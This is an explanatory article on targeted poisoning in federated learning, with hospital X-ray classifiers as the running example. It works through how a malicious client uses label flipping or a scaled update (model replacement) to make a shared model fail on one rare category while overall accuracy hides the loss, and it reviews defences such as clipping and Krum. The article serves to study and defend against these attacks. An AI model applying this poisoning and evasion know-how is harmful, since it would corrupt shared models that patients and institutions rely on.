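# Targeted Poisoning in Federated Learning: How One Client Can Harm a Single Category While Overall Accuracy Holds, and What Detection Catches

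## Federated learning and how an average hides a failing category

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the many parties who hold them. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The server averages these changes and applies the average to the shared model. The name comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a 2016 Google paper by McMahan, Moore and colleagues. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the messages they type are good training material but too private to collect. Hospitals have adopted the method for much the same reason.

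Federated learning depends on honest clients. In targeted poisoning, a malicious client sends changes that make the shared model fail on one category (one of the answers it can give, such as one disease) while it still answers the rest correctly. This is easy to overlook because people usually judge a model first by its overall accuracy, the share of all test cases it gets right, and a rare disease contributes very little to that figure.

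### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

1. The server selects the clients that will take part.
2. The server sends them the current shared model.
3. Each client trains that model on its own data.
4. The server collects the results and combines them.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

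In the third step, the client trains the model in the ordinary way, going through its records in small batches. After each batch, it shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on that batch. A hospital with 1,000 images that goes through them five times in batches of 50 makes 100 such shifts. The client's update is the difference between the model it ends with, $W_i$, and the shared model it received, $G_{t-1}$: $\Delta_i = W_i - G_{t-1}$.

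For the fourth step there are many rules. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, call federated averaging the most used of them. With $K$ clients in the round, of which client $i$ holds $n_i$ training examples, the new model is the old model plus the weighted mean of the updates:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_K}$$

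Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 images, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One parameter of the shared model starts at 0.500. Local training raises it by 0.10 at the first hospital and by 0.02 at the second, and lowers it by 0.03 at the third. The weighted mean of these changes is 0.010 + 0.006 − 0.018 = −0.002, so the new value is 0.498. The server does the same for every other parameter. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the clients' finished models instead of their updates, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

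Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks often gives a useless model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, the averaged network performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server starts every round of federated learning by sending all clients the same model. Each update is then a step away from a common point, and the server can add the steps together.

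The formula has no term that tests an update's quality, so whatever a client puts into $\Delta_i$ reaches the shared model, multiplied by $w_i$. A platform can add its own checks, but when Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared nine industry platforms in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, they listed a safeguard against poisoning for only two.

### Hospitals, phones and data out of sight

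Federations come in two very different sizes. In the smaller kind, Avent and colleagues estimate that 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train together. The server can identify each one, they are almost always online, and most take part in every round. In the larger kind, the clients are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion of them, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. If it picks 1,000 from a million eligible phones, each phone takes part about once in a thousand rounds.

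This difference greatly affects how worried one should be. Chen and colleagues object that much of the research on poisoning assumes attackers who are present in every round and make up 20% to 50% of the clients. In their example, the server draws 10 of 100 clients at random each round, and an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four of the ten. When they repeated well-known attacks under more realistic conditions, the results became unstable and varied with the dataset, and several attacks stopped working or visibly damaged the rest of the model.

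Their argument concerns phones, and only half of it applies to hospitals. Large coalitions of attackers are implausible there too, but hospitals in a federation do take part in every round, which they consider an unrealistic assumption for phones. One malicious hospital among twenty would be only 5% of the participants but could attack in every round.

The server holds none of the training data in either kind of federation. Keeping the data where they are is the purpose of the method, and in medicine privacy law and contracts often leave no other way to train together. The server therefore cannot open a hospital's files and check whether the image marked "pneumonia" shows pneumonia. It receives a long list of numbers from each client instead. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) simulated a federation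 of four medical centres around a network with about 27 million parameters, so each centre's update contained about 27 million numbers in every round. Even innocent mistakes are hard to find in such updates. Avent and colleagues point out that if one client's software inverts the pixels of its images, the server has no direct means of noticing. Some federations also use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single one.

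### The dishonest client

The attacker in targeted poisoning is a legitimate client in the federation. The server and the other clients follow the protocol. The attacker knows the shared model, because the server sends it to every client, but does not see the other clients' data. The attacker aims to make the model fail on one category and work on the rest, so that the federation still deploys it.

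Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, use nearly the same threat model for medicine, with one compromised institution among many honest ones. They point out that the attacker could be an individual working at the hospital, since radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts all have access to training data in their normal work, and any of them could alter it without the hospital knowing.

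A dishonest client can corrupt its own data and then train honestly on them, or it can tamper with the update directly. In label flipping, for example, it corrupts the data by relabelling its examples of one category as another. Avent and colleagues note that corrupting data is a special case of tampering with the update, because false data do harm only through the update they produce. A defence against any false update would therefore also work against false data. This threat model excludes an attacker who controls the server. Such an attacker could alter the shared model directly, and screening clients would not help.

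Three other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with this one, and each calls for a different response.

An attack on the whole model aims to make it useless for everyone. In a simulation by Raggio and colleagues, the network turned brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans, and one centre added random noise to its training images. With a lot of noise, plain averaging left the shared model unusable, a failure that would be easy to notice. Taking the median of the updates instead of the mean repaired most of the damage. With only 10% noise, the median helped less reliably, and the researchers suspect that such mild noise may look just like the natural differences between centres' scanners.

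A trigger backdoor is a planted failure that appears only when an input carries a chosen mark. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual artefact is present. According to Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, the model behaves normally on images without the mark, so its score on ordinary test data stays the same. Many papers use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, but the distinction matters to a defender. A tester with ordinary labelled X-rays can discover that a model fails on every collapsed lung by checking those cases separately, but can't discover a failure that occurs only when an X-ray has a mark in one corner. The distinction is less sharp when the attacker chooses a natural feature as the trigger, such as the green paint itself, because the failure then appears in ordinary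 images, though in very few of them.

Honest error is the hardest of the three to handle because it can look exactly like an attack. Clients with bad labels, poor cameras or an unusual mix of cases send distorted updates in good faith.

Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained a detector of abnormal behaviour in networked sensors and medical devices, with no attacker in the experiment. With all the data in one place, the detector's recall was 0.993. Recall is the share of cases in a category that the model assigns to it, here the share of real anomalies that it flagged. When clients with very uneven data trained the same kind of model by federated averaging, recall fell to 0.530, and to 0.290 for the medical devices. The area under the ROC curve, a standard summary score, was still 0.995. That score measures how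 well a model ranks anomalies above normal records and ignores where the alarm threshold sits. The model ranked them almost perfectly, but nearly half of the anomalies still fell below the threshold. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, lists unexpected imbalances in accuracy among the ordinary drawbacks of the method. A federation that finds low recall for one disease therefore still has to determine whether someone caused it on purpose.

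### Use in medicine, and known incidents

Medical federations are in operation, though research about them is far more common than routine use. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a hospital network, run by Apheris, with data from more than 50,000 patients, and another network in which nine pharmaceutical companies jointly train structural biology models. *衛福部拚AI模式開發！啟用「跨國聯邦學習平台」 促成台泰合作* (林, 2026) reports that Taiwan's health ministry opened a national platform in January 2026 after a trial with 16 hospitals and hopes to extend it to nearly 100 regional hospitals. In September 2026, seven European hospitals were testing a cardiology platform on real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform*.

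*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a 2026 review, reports that only 13% of studies involved real clinical deployment. Of the 22 studies in *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, another 2026 review, nine used real data from several sites, and none explicitly reported a formal analysis by patient subgroup. Such an analysis would reveal a narrow failure.

No confirmed poisoning of a working medical federation appears to be on the public record. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which one compromised institution makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers at every participating hospital, but they label all their scenarios as projections, "not documented incidents". Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues promise documented incidents in the abstract of *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, but name none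 there. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, from expert judgement rather than measurement, that their rare-cancer scenario would go unnoticed for more than a year, and a hospital that did notice the errors might well attribute them to uneven data.

### Overall accuracy as a weighted sum

The reason such a failure can stay hidden is a matter of arithmetic. Let a test set contain $N$ cases, of which $N_c$ truly belong to category $c$, and let the model get $T_c$ of those right. Overall accuracy $A$ is the total number right divided by $N$:

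$$A = \frac{\sum_c T_c}{N} = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\cdot\frac{T_c}{N_c} = \sum_c \pi_c R_c$$

Here $\pi_c = N_c/N$ is the prevalence of the category, its share of all cases, and $R_c = T_c/N_c$ is its recall. Overall accuracy is thus an average of the recalls in which each category counts in proportion to how common it is. If the recall of a single category $k$ changes and the others stay put, then

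$$\Delta A = \pi_k\,\Delta R_k$$

Suppose twenty hospitals train a shared model to sort X-rays into ten findings, exactly one per image. Each hospital's update has a weight of 1/20 in the average. The federation sets aside 5,000 labelled images that no hospital trains on, and 50 of them (1%) show a collapsed lung. Before the attack, the model recognises 85% of the collapsed lungs and classifies 4,500 images correctly, for an overall accuracy of 90.0%. One hospital then poisons the training, and recall for collapsed lung falls to 45%.

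The targeted finding's recall falls by 40 percentage points, and the formula multiplies that by 0.01. Overall accuracy therefore drops by only 0.4 points, to 89.6%, and the model labels 4,480 images correctly instead of 4,500. The 20 newly misclassified images receive other labels, but recall for the other nine findings doesn't change, because a finding's recall counts only the cases that truly have it.

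The change is much larger for patients. If the twenty hospitals together took 200,000 X-rays a year with the same mix of findings, 2,000 of them would show a collapsed lung. The model would have missed 300 of these before the attack and would miss 1,100 after it.

The rarer the category, the less its failure lowers overall accuracy. The table applies the same 40-point fall to categories of different prevalence, starting each time from 90.0% overall accuracy.

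| Prevalence of the category | Images among 5,000 | Overall accuracy after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 89.96% |
| 1% | 50 | 89.6% |
| 5% | 250 | 88.0% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 78.0% |

Anyone would notice the drop in the last row. Most federations would accept the second row, partly because 0.4 points is about the size of the chance error in an accuracy measured on 5,000 images. Ordinary training progress can also hide the drop. If the model's recall on the other nine findings rises by an average of 0.4 points over the same rounds, as may well happen while training is still under way, overall accuracy does not fall. Even if the attack were total and the model never again recognised a collapsed lung, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.01 × 85 = 0.85 points, to 89.15%.

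## How one client's update turns the model against one category

The twenty-hospital example assumed that one hospital could cut recall for collapsed lung from 85% to 45%. Whether that is possible depends on how wrong labels change the model's parameters during training, and on how much of that change remains after the server averages it with nineteen honest updates.

### The gradient in the output layer

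A neural network that classifies images works in layers. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called activations, that describe its features. The last one, the output layer, turns these activations $a$ into one score per category. For category $i$ it has a list of weights $w_i$, one for each activation, and a constant $b_i$:

$$o_i = w_i \cdot a + b_i$$

These are the only parameters in the network that belong to a single category, since all categories share the earlier layers.

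A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then measures the error on each image by the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled category $t$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_t = -o_t + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain of the label, and it grows without limit as the probability of the label approaches zero. To reduce the loss, training computes its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Take the score $o_i$ first. The term $-o_t$ contributes −1 if $i$ is the labelled category and nothing otherwise. The logarithm contributes $e^{o_i}/\sum_j e^{o_j}$, which is just $p_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for the labelled category and 0 for the others,

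$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} = p_i - y_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = p_i - y_i$$

The gradient for a category's weights is thus the predicted probability minus the label, $p_i - y_i$, times the incoming activations. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) derive this result in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* to explain what an attacker's update looks like. Training moves every parameter a small step against its gradient, so a category's score falls when $p_i - y_i$ is positive and rises when it is negative. Only the labelled category has a negative value, so each training image raises that category's score and lowers all the others, most strongly those to which the model gave a high probability.

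### A flipped label in numbers

Suppose a hospital trains the shared model on an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung. The model gives "collapsed lung" a probability of 0.70 and "normal" 0.20. The table shows $p_i - y_i$ under the correct label and after the hospital relabels the image as normal.

| Category | Probability | Correct label | Flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
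| Normal | 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Other seven, together | 0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

Only the first two rows differ. The honest and false gradients use the same model and image, and therefore the same probabilities, so they differ only through $y$. Compared with the honest gradient, the false one differs by $+a$ in the weights for collapsed lung and $-a$ in the weights for normal, and is the same in the rest of the output layer.

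Suppose the activations are (2, 0, 1) and the step size is 0.1. The activations and the constant together contribute 2² + 0² + 1² + 1 = 6, so each score changes by −0.1 × 6 = −0.6 times its value in the table. With the correct label, the probability of collapsed lung rises from 0.70 to 0.75. With the flipped label, it falls to 0.52, while normal rises from 0.20 to 0.37 and pneumonia from 0.06 to 0.07. After a second step on the same false label, the hospital's copy of the model classifies the image as normal.

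The other categories don't escape completely, since training also adjusts the shared earlier layers, but the effect on them is small. Jebreel and colleagues add that the contrast grows as training goes on. When the shared model has become 99% sure of a typical collapsed lung, the correct label produces a value of only −0.01 and the flipped label one of +0.99. Honest clients by then agree with the model about nearly everything and send little that is new, but the attacker still disagrees strongly about two categories. (Some defences look for exactly this.)

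### One client among twenty

These changes affect only one hospital's copy of the model, and that copy's update makes up 1/20 of the server's average. If every hospital trains on one such image, each honest hospital raises the weight that links the first activation to collapsed lung by 0.1 × 0.30 × 2 = 0.06, and the malicious one lowers it by 0.1 × 0.70 × 2 = 0.14. The average change is (19 × 0.06 − 0.14)/20 = 0.05, so the weight still rises, but by slightly less than the 0.06 it would have without the attack.

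Over many rounds the two sides reach a balance. Let $q$ be the share of the federation's collapsed-lung images that carry the false label. An honest image contributes $p - 1$ and a false one contributes $p$, and these cancel when

$$(1-q)(p-1) + q\,p = 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p = 1 - q$$

With one false label in twenty, the model ends up 95% sure of a typical collapsed lung and still gives the right answer. Ambiguous images are easier to turn. Suppose that among X-rays of a certain appearance a fraction $p_0$ truly shows a collapsed lung and a fraction $f_0$ is normal. A model that fits the poisoned labels perfectly gives collapsed lung a probability of $(1-q)p_0$ and normal $f_0 + q\,p_0$, so its answer changes once

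$$q > \frac{p_0 - f_0}{2p_0}$$

For clear images, with $p_0 = 0.95$ and $f_0 = 0.03$, the attacker needs 48% of the category's labels. For doubtful ones, with $p_0 = 0.55$ and $f_0 = 0.40$, 14% is enough. These figures are idealised, since real networks don't fit labels perfectly, but they are a useful first estimate. An attacker with a small share of the labels would change the model's predictions on borderline images but not on clear ones.

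### Scaling

An attacker who can tamper with the update itself can undo the dilution. Suppose the attacker has trained a model $X$ that fails in the desired way. Instead of the true difference $X - G_{t-1}$, the attacker sends that difference multiplied by a factor $\gamma$. With $K$ equally weighted clients, the new shared model is

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \frac{\gamma}{K}(X - G_{t-1}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_i$$

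If $\gamma = K$, the old model cancels out, leaving $X$ plus the diluted honest updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) called this "model replacement". If the server weights clients by their number of cases, the factor is the total number of cases divided by the attacker's own, according to *Attack of the Tails* (2020). A hospital with 1,000 of 10,000 images would need a factor of 10, and one with 6,000 would need about 1.7.

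The replacement is nearly exact only near the end of training, when honest updates are small. Earlier in training, larger honest updates pull the model away from $X$ again. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) consider the method ineffective before the model has converged.

Scaling makes the false update stand out. An update's size is usually measured by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so multiplying every entry by 20 makes the update 20 times as long. If the false update was originally about as long as an honest one, the server now receives nineteen updates of similar length and one about 20 times as long. Multiplying by 5 instead makes the update five times as long and raises its weight in the average from 5% to 25%. For the single model weight above, a factor of 20 turns the rise of 0.05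 into a fall of 0.083, while a factor of 5 still leaves a rise of 0.022.

Experiments confirm that scaling an update can be very effective. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted failures tied to a chosen feature, such as labelling cars with a racing stripe as birds. One scaled update in one round was enough to make the shared model produce the intended mistake on all the chosen inputs. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers who scaled their updates reached a 50% success rate, while attackers who only corrupted their data needed 400 participants to reach the same rate.

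Other results are less favourable to the attacker. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a single attacker had little success without scaling its update and almost complete success when scaling it by 100, but the planted failure generally weakened after about 20 rounds without further poisoning. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also notes that a lone attacker's effect may fade as honest training overwrites it, and describes model replacement as effective but less realistic in practice. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that scaling by factors of 5 and 10 raised attack success only slightly and lowered overall accuracy. This is likely because scaling multiplies everything in the update, including the quirks of one client's data, and so damages categories the attacker meant to leave alone. The drop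 in overall accuracy may then expose the attack.

### Label flipping in a simulated federation

Label flipping requires access only to the labels, not to the training software. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, measured how much harm it can do on its own. They split the training data evenly among 50 simulated clients, and the server picked 5 of them at random in each of 200 rounds. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing in ten equally common categories, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing. In the standard setting, 5 of the 50 clients (10%) were malicious, and the researchers averaged the results of ten runs.

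The CIFAR-10 experiments tested three label flips: airplanes to birds, automobiles to trucks and dogs to cats. Recall for the attacked category fell by 6.3, 6.2 and 6.1 points respectively. Recall for the category whose label replaced it rose by 1.6 to 3.0 points, as expected if the model now predicts that label more often. The changes in the other eight categories added up to at most 0.34 points. Since each category makes up a tenth of the test set, overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. Results on the clothing images varied more, with recall falling by 2.2 points for trousers relabelled as dresses and 10.0 for coats relabelled as shirts.

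The harm grew faster than the number of attackers. For dogs relabelled as cats, the losses were as follows.

| Malicious clients | Fall in recall for dogs, in points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

(The paper gives two values for the 10% setting, so the figure here differs from the 6.1 points above.) In the last row, with 40% malicious clients, the model recognised no dogs, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Missing every dog should by itself have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. The drop was probably smaller because the model now tended to label ambiguous animals as cats, and so got more of the cats right.

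This steep rise fits the idea that small attacks change the model's answers only on ambiguous images, while larger ones also change them on clear images. But the fall to zero is steeper than the idealised balance predicts. Random client selection may explain part of the difference. When 20 of 50 clients are malicious, they fill at least three of the five places in about 31% of rounds, and in those rounds most of the dogs have the wrong label.

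It is hard to predict which category will suffer most. An honestly trained model mistook dogs for cats 200 times in the test set and airplanes for birds only 16 times, but that doesn't necessarily make dogs the easier target. In four of the six comparisons that Tolpegin and colleagues highlight, the most vulnerable pair was the one the model had confused least. A hospital network therefore can't watch only the diseases its model already confuses.

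### Early and late poisoning

Tolpegin and colleagues also varied when the attack took place. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall for the attacked category dropped during those rounds and recovered soon after. The final model performed about as well as an unpoisoned one, although a few runs on CIFAR-10 needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. The gradient makes this recovery plausible. When the attackers leave, the model gives dogs a low probability of being dogs, so $p - 1$ is close to −1 and each correctly labeled dog image produces a large correction.

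Poisoning only after round 75 did more harm, but its effect was just as short-lived. Recall swung from one round to the next, depending on how many malicious clients the server picked. Picking three or four more than in the previous round could lower recall by 40 to 60 points, and a similar decrease could restore it. As a result, when the final round included at least one malicious client, recall for the attacked category was on average 12.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.5 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when it included none. Recall for coats was 51.5% with a malicious client in the final round and 89.6% without one.

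These results suggest one advantage and one disadvantage for a federation of hospitals. The same twenty members take part in every round, so the attacker's share of the average never jumps from 0 to 20% or more, as it can when a server picks five clients per round. But a malicious hospital that stays to the end is also there for the last round, so there are no rounds without it in which honest training could repair the damage.

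### Why 1,000 mislabelled copies had no effect

Bhagoji and colleagues appear to have reached the opposite conclusion about corrupted data. They divided Fashion-MNIST among ten clients, all of which took part in every round, and made one malicious. The attacker wanted the shared model to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. The researchers added 1,000 copies of the sandal, labelled "sneaker", to that client's training data, using identical copies in one version and copies with slight random noise in another. The shared model still classified the sandal correctly. They note that about 50 poisoned examples can be enough for such an attack in ordinary centralised training. When the malicious client instead trained directly for the false answer and multiplied its update by ten, the shared model gave the wrong answer with high confidence after three rounds.

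The many copies had little effect because the gradient shrinks as the client trains on them. After the first few dozen, the client's model already classifies the sandal as a sneaker, so $p_i - y_i$ is close to zero and the remaining copies hardly change the update. Averaging then reduces that update to a tenth of its size. The nine honest clients also hold about 5,400 correctly labelled sandals, and their updates move the model back in every round.

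The two studies also measure different things. Tolpegin and colleagues corrupted a tenth of all the federation's images of a category and counted how many of 1,000 test images the model then missed. A loss of about 6 percentage points means that about 60 answers changed. An attack on one randomly chosen dog image would therefore have failed about 94% of the time, so it is not surprising that Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on a single sandal failed. Unscaled label flipping is unlikely to change one chosen patient's diagnosis, but it can make a model slightly worse at diagnosing one disease.

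### The attacker's share of the category

In both experiments the data were spread evenly, so 10% of the clients also held 10% of every category. Real hospitals have different mixes of data, so 10% of them may hold more or less than 10% of a given category. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) simulated ten clients with very uneven collections of hand-drawn sketches. The clients started from a network that was already 97.5% accurate and trained only its output layer for 50 rounds. Malicious clients relabelled their circles as donuts. The attack success rate is the share of test circles that the final model classified as donuts.

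| Malicious clients | Their share of all training data | Share of all circles relabelled | Attack success rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five malicious clients with half of all the data had no effect because they held only 21.4% of the circles. Three others, with a third of the data but nearly two thirds of the circles, did measurable harm. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the share of the category's examples with a false label determines whether the attack succeeds. Federated averaging roughly fits the pooled data of all clients, so the model learns to label circles "donut" only when most of the pooled circles carry that label.

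Each row is a single run, so small differences mean little, and the attack with three clients was still gaining slowly when the experiment ended. The threshold is also likely to be lower elsewhere. Tolpegin and colleagues saw clear losses with only 10% of a category relabelled, but they trained their network from scratch. Without an attack, it recognised only 69% of dogs, and many of its answers won by a small margin. A medical model that struggles with a difficult disease is probably more like theirs than like a nearly perfect recogniser of sketches.

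The hospital that holds the most images of a rare disease could also do the most harm to the model's performance on it, through malice or through errors in its own records. Suppose twenty hospitals hold 5,000 training images each, and 200 of the 100,000 images show a certain rare tumour. If the cases are spread evenly, each hospital has ten of them, and a malicious one can falsify 5% of the tumour's labels. If a specialist centre treats most of these patients and holds 120 of the 200 images, it can falsify 60%. Its weight in the average is 1/20 in both cases, and it doesn't need to scale up its update. Hospitals that never see the tumour can't compensate, because they have no images that would raise the model's score for it.

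### Harm without a false update

The same dependence allows an attack in which every client trains honestly. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied an adversary who controls part of the network between clients and server and blocks updates from clients that hold examples of a chosen category. Once all of those clients are blocked, the remaining updates come only from images with $y_i = 0$, so the gradient for the category's score is always positive and every training step lowers that score.

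In one text-classification experiment, blocking only five clients reduced accuracy on the target category from 87% to 17%. In another, 15 of 60 clients held the category. The model lost all accuracy on the category when the adversary blocked those 15 from the start, but kept most of it when the adversary blocked 15 clients at random. The average loss in overall accuracy was at most about 4%. Even without an attack, categories held by few clients had lower accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy for the chosen digit was 80% when 15 of 100 clients held it and 66% when 9 did.

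Checks for suspicious updates can't help here, since none arrive. Severi and colleagues had the server estimate which clients improve its results on the category and select those clients more often. In the first experiment, this raised accuracy to 96%, above the level before the attack. However, this defense requires the server to have a choice among clients. If every hospital already takes part in every round, the federation can only notice that a member has stopped sending updates.

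### How many malicious clients are realistic

Tolpegin and colleagues needed 10% of clients to be malicious to cause a loss of about six points. Researchers have disputed for years whether anyone could control that many, and Chen and colleagues have similarly objected to unrealistic experiments on phones.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the University of Massachusetts and Google, makes the fullest case for doubting that such attacks are practical. Some well-known attacks assume that 25% of clients are malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's keyboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each, or rent or build a network of hacked ones and keep it hidden from security software. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who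 only corrupt data and 0.01% for those who tamper with updates, which would still be 100,000 phones. At these levels, with plain averaging, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with corrupted data and to 82.9% with tampered updates. Simple limits on the length of updates reduced most losses to less than a percentage point. The losses are small mainly because the server picks so few phones per round that many rounds contain no attacker.

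Critics reply that an attacker needn't hack real phones. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, agree that large numbers of compromised genuine clients are unrealistic, and propose that the attacker create fake ones instead. A laptop running Android emulators can imitate many phones at once, according to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024). *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) had already noted that when every client has equal influence, enough fake clients can outvote any number of honest ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that a provider who can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before starting federated learning.

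Both sides may be right about different systems. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which shares one author with the sceptical paper, separates the two cases. In well-protected services such as Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri, less than 1% of clients are compromised. In applications built on third-party software, with weaker checks on who joins, more than 10% of clients may be fake.

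Neither description fits a medical federation well. Its members know each other and sign contracts, so an attacker can't enroll a fake hospital. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to break into a professionally run institution and stay there throughout training, or persuade a member to risk criminal liability. They call tampering with updates impractical in this setting. They also simulated 50 institutions whose individual customers or patients supplied false data, and found no effect even with plain averaging.

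This is good evidence against large coalitions of hospitals, but weaker evidence against a single insider who changes labels. Such a person doesn't need to break into anything, and one hospital's 5% share is fifty times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for corrupted data on phones. They also tested only attacks on the whole model and measured the damage by overall accuracy, which barely changes when the model fails on one rare category. They note in an appendix that simple label flipping can cause a narrow failure even in defended systems where it has no effect on the model as a whole.

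## Screening whole updates for outliers

A hospital employee can relabel images without accomplices, but the hospital still has to send its update to the server, which can compare it with the nineteen others. Update screening makes these comparisons, then removes or shrinks the updates that look unusual. It needs only the updates that the server already receives.

Some protection of this kind is necessary, because a weighted average has none of its own. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single client can make any weighted sum of updates equal any result $U$. If the client's weight is $w_K$, it sends

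$$\Delta_K = \frac{1}{w_K}\Big(U - \sum_{i<K} w_i\,\Delta_i\Big)$$

and the other updates cancel out. A real attacker doesn't know the other updates, but scaling comes close to the same result. Papers in this field call a client that may send anything at all "Byzantine", and a combining rule that limits such a client's influence "Byzantine-robust".

The twenty hospitals can serve as a test case for each rule. In this example, every honest update has length 1. The malicious hospital has relabelled its collapsed-lung cases as normal, and its update also has length 1, or length 20 if the hospital multiplies it by 20 before sending it.

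### Limiting the length

The simplest rule, called clipping or norm bounding, shrinks every update that is longer than a limit $C$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

The rule relies on harmful updates being longer than honest ones. With $C = 1$, the server multiplies the scaled update by 1/20, which undoes the hospital's scaling and returns the update to 5% of the average, the same as any other hospital's. In the earlier example of a single model weight, clipping turns the fall of 0.083 back into a rise of 0.05. But if the hospital never scales its update, clipping does nothing to it, and the flipped labels still affect the average with the usual 5% weight of one hospital in twenty.

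The limit is hard to set. If the server chooses $C = 3$ to spare honest hospitals with unusually long updates, an attacker can have up to three times an ordinary hospital's influence. A fixed limit also becomes looser during training because honest updates get shorter. Once their length falls to 0.2, a limit of 1 lets an attacker scale an update of that length by 5. A limit that follows the median length in each round avoids this loosening.

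In experiments, clipping has had a large but incomplete benefit. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that it considerably limited the known backdoor attacks on a set of handwritten characters. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested clipping on text. A limit of 10 lowered the attack success rate to between 60% and 70% on three tasks with Reddit comments, and a limit of 15 lowered it to about 43% on a set of tweets. Adding random noise to the clipped updates lowered the rate on the tweets to about 35%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that limits and noise strong enough to stop their attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

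### Distances between updates

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks for the update with the closest neighbours. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) The server first assumes that at most $f$ of the $K$ clients are malicious. It then gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $K-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

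Here $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. Krum applies the update with the lowest score to the shared model and discards the rest. The score leaves out the most distant updates because Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat a rule that sums the distances to every other update.

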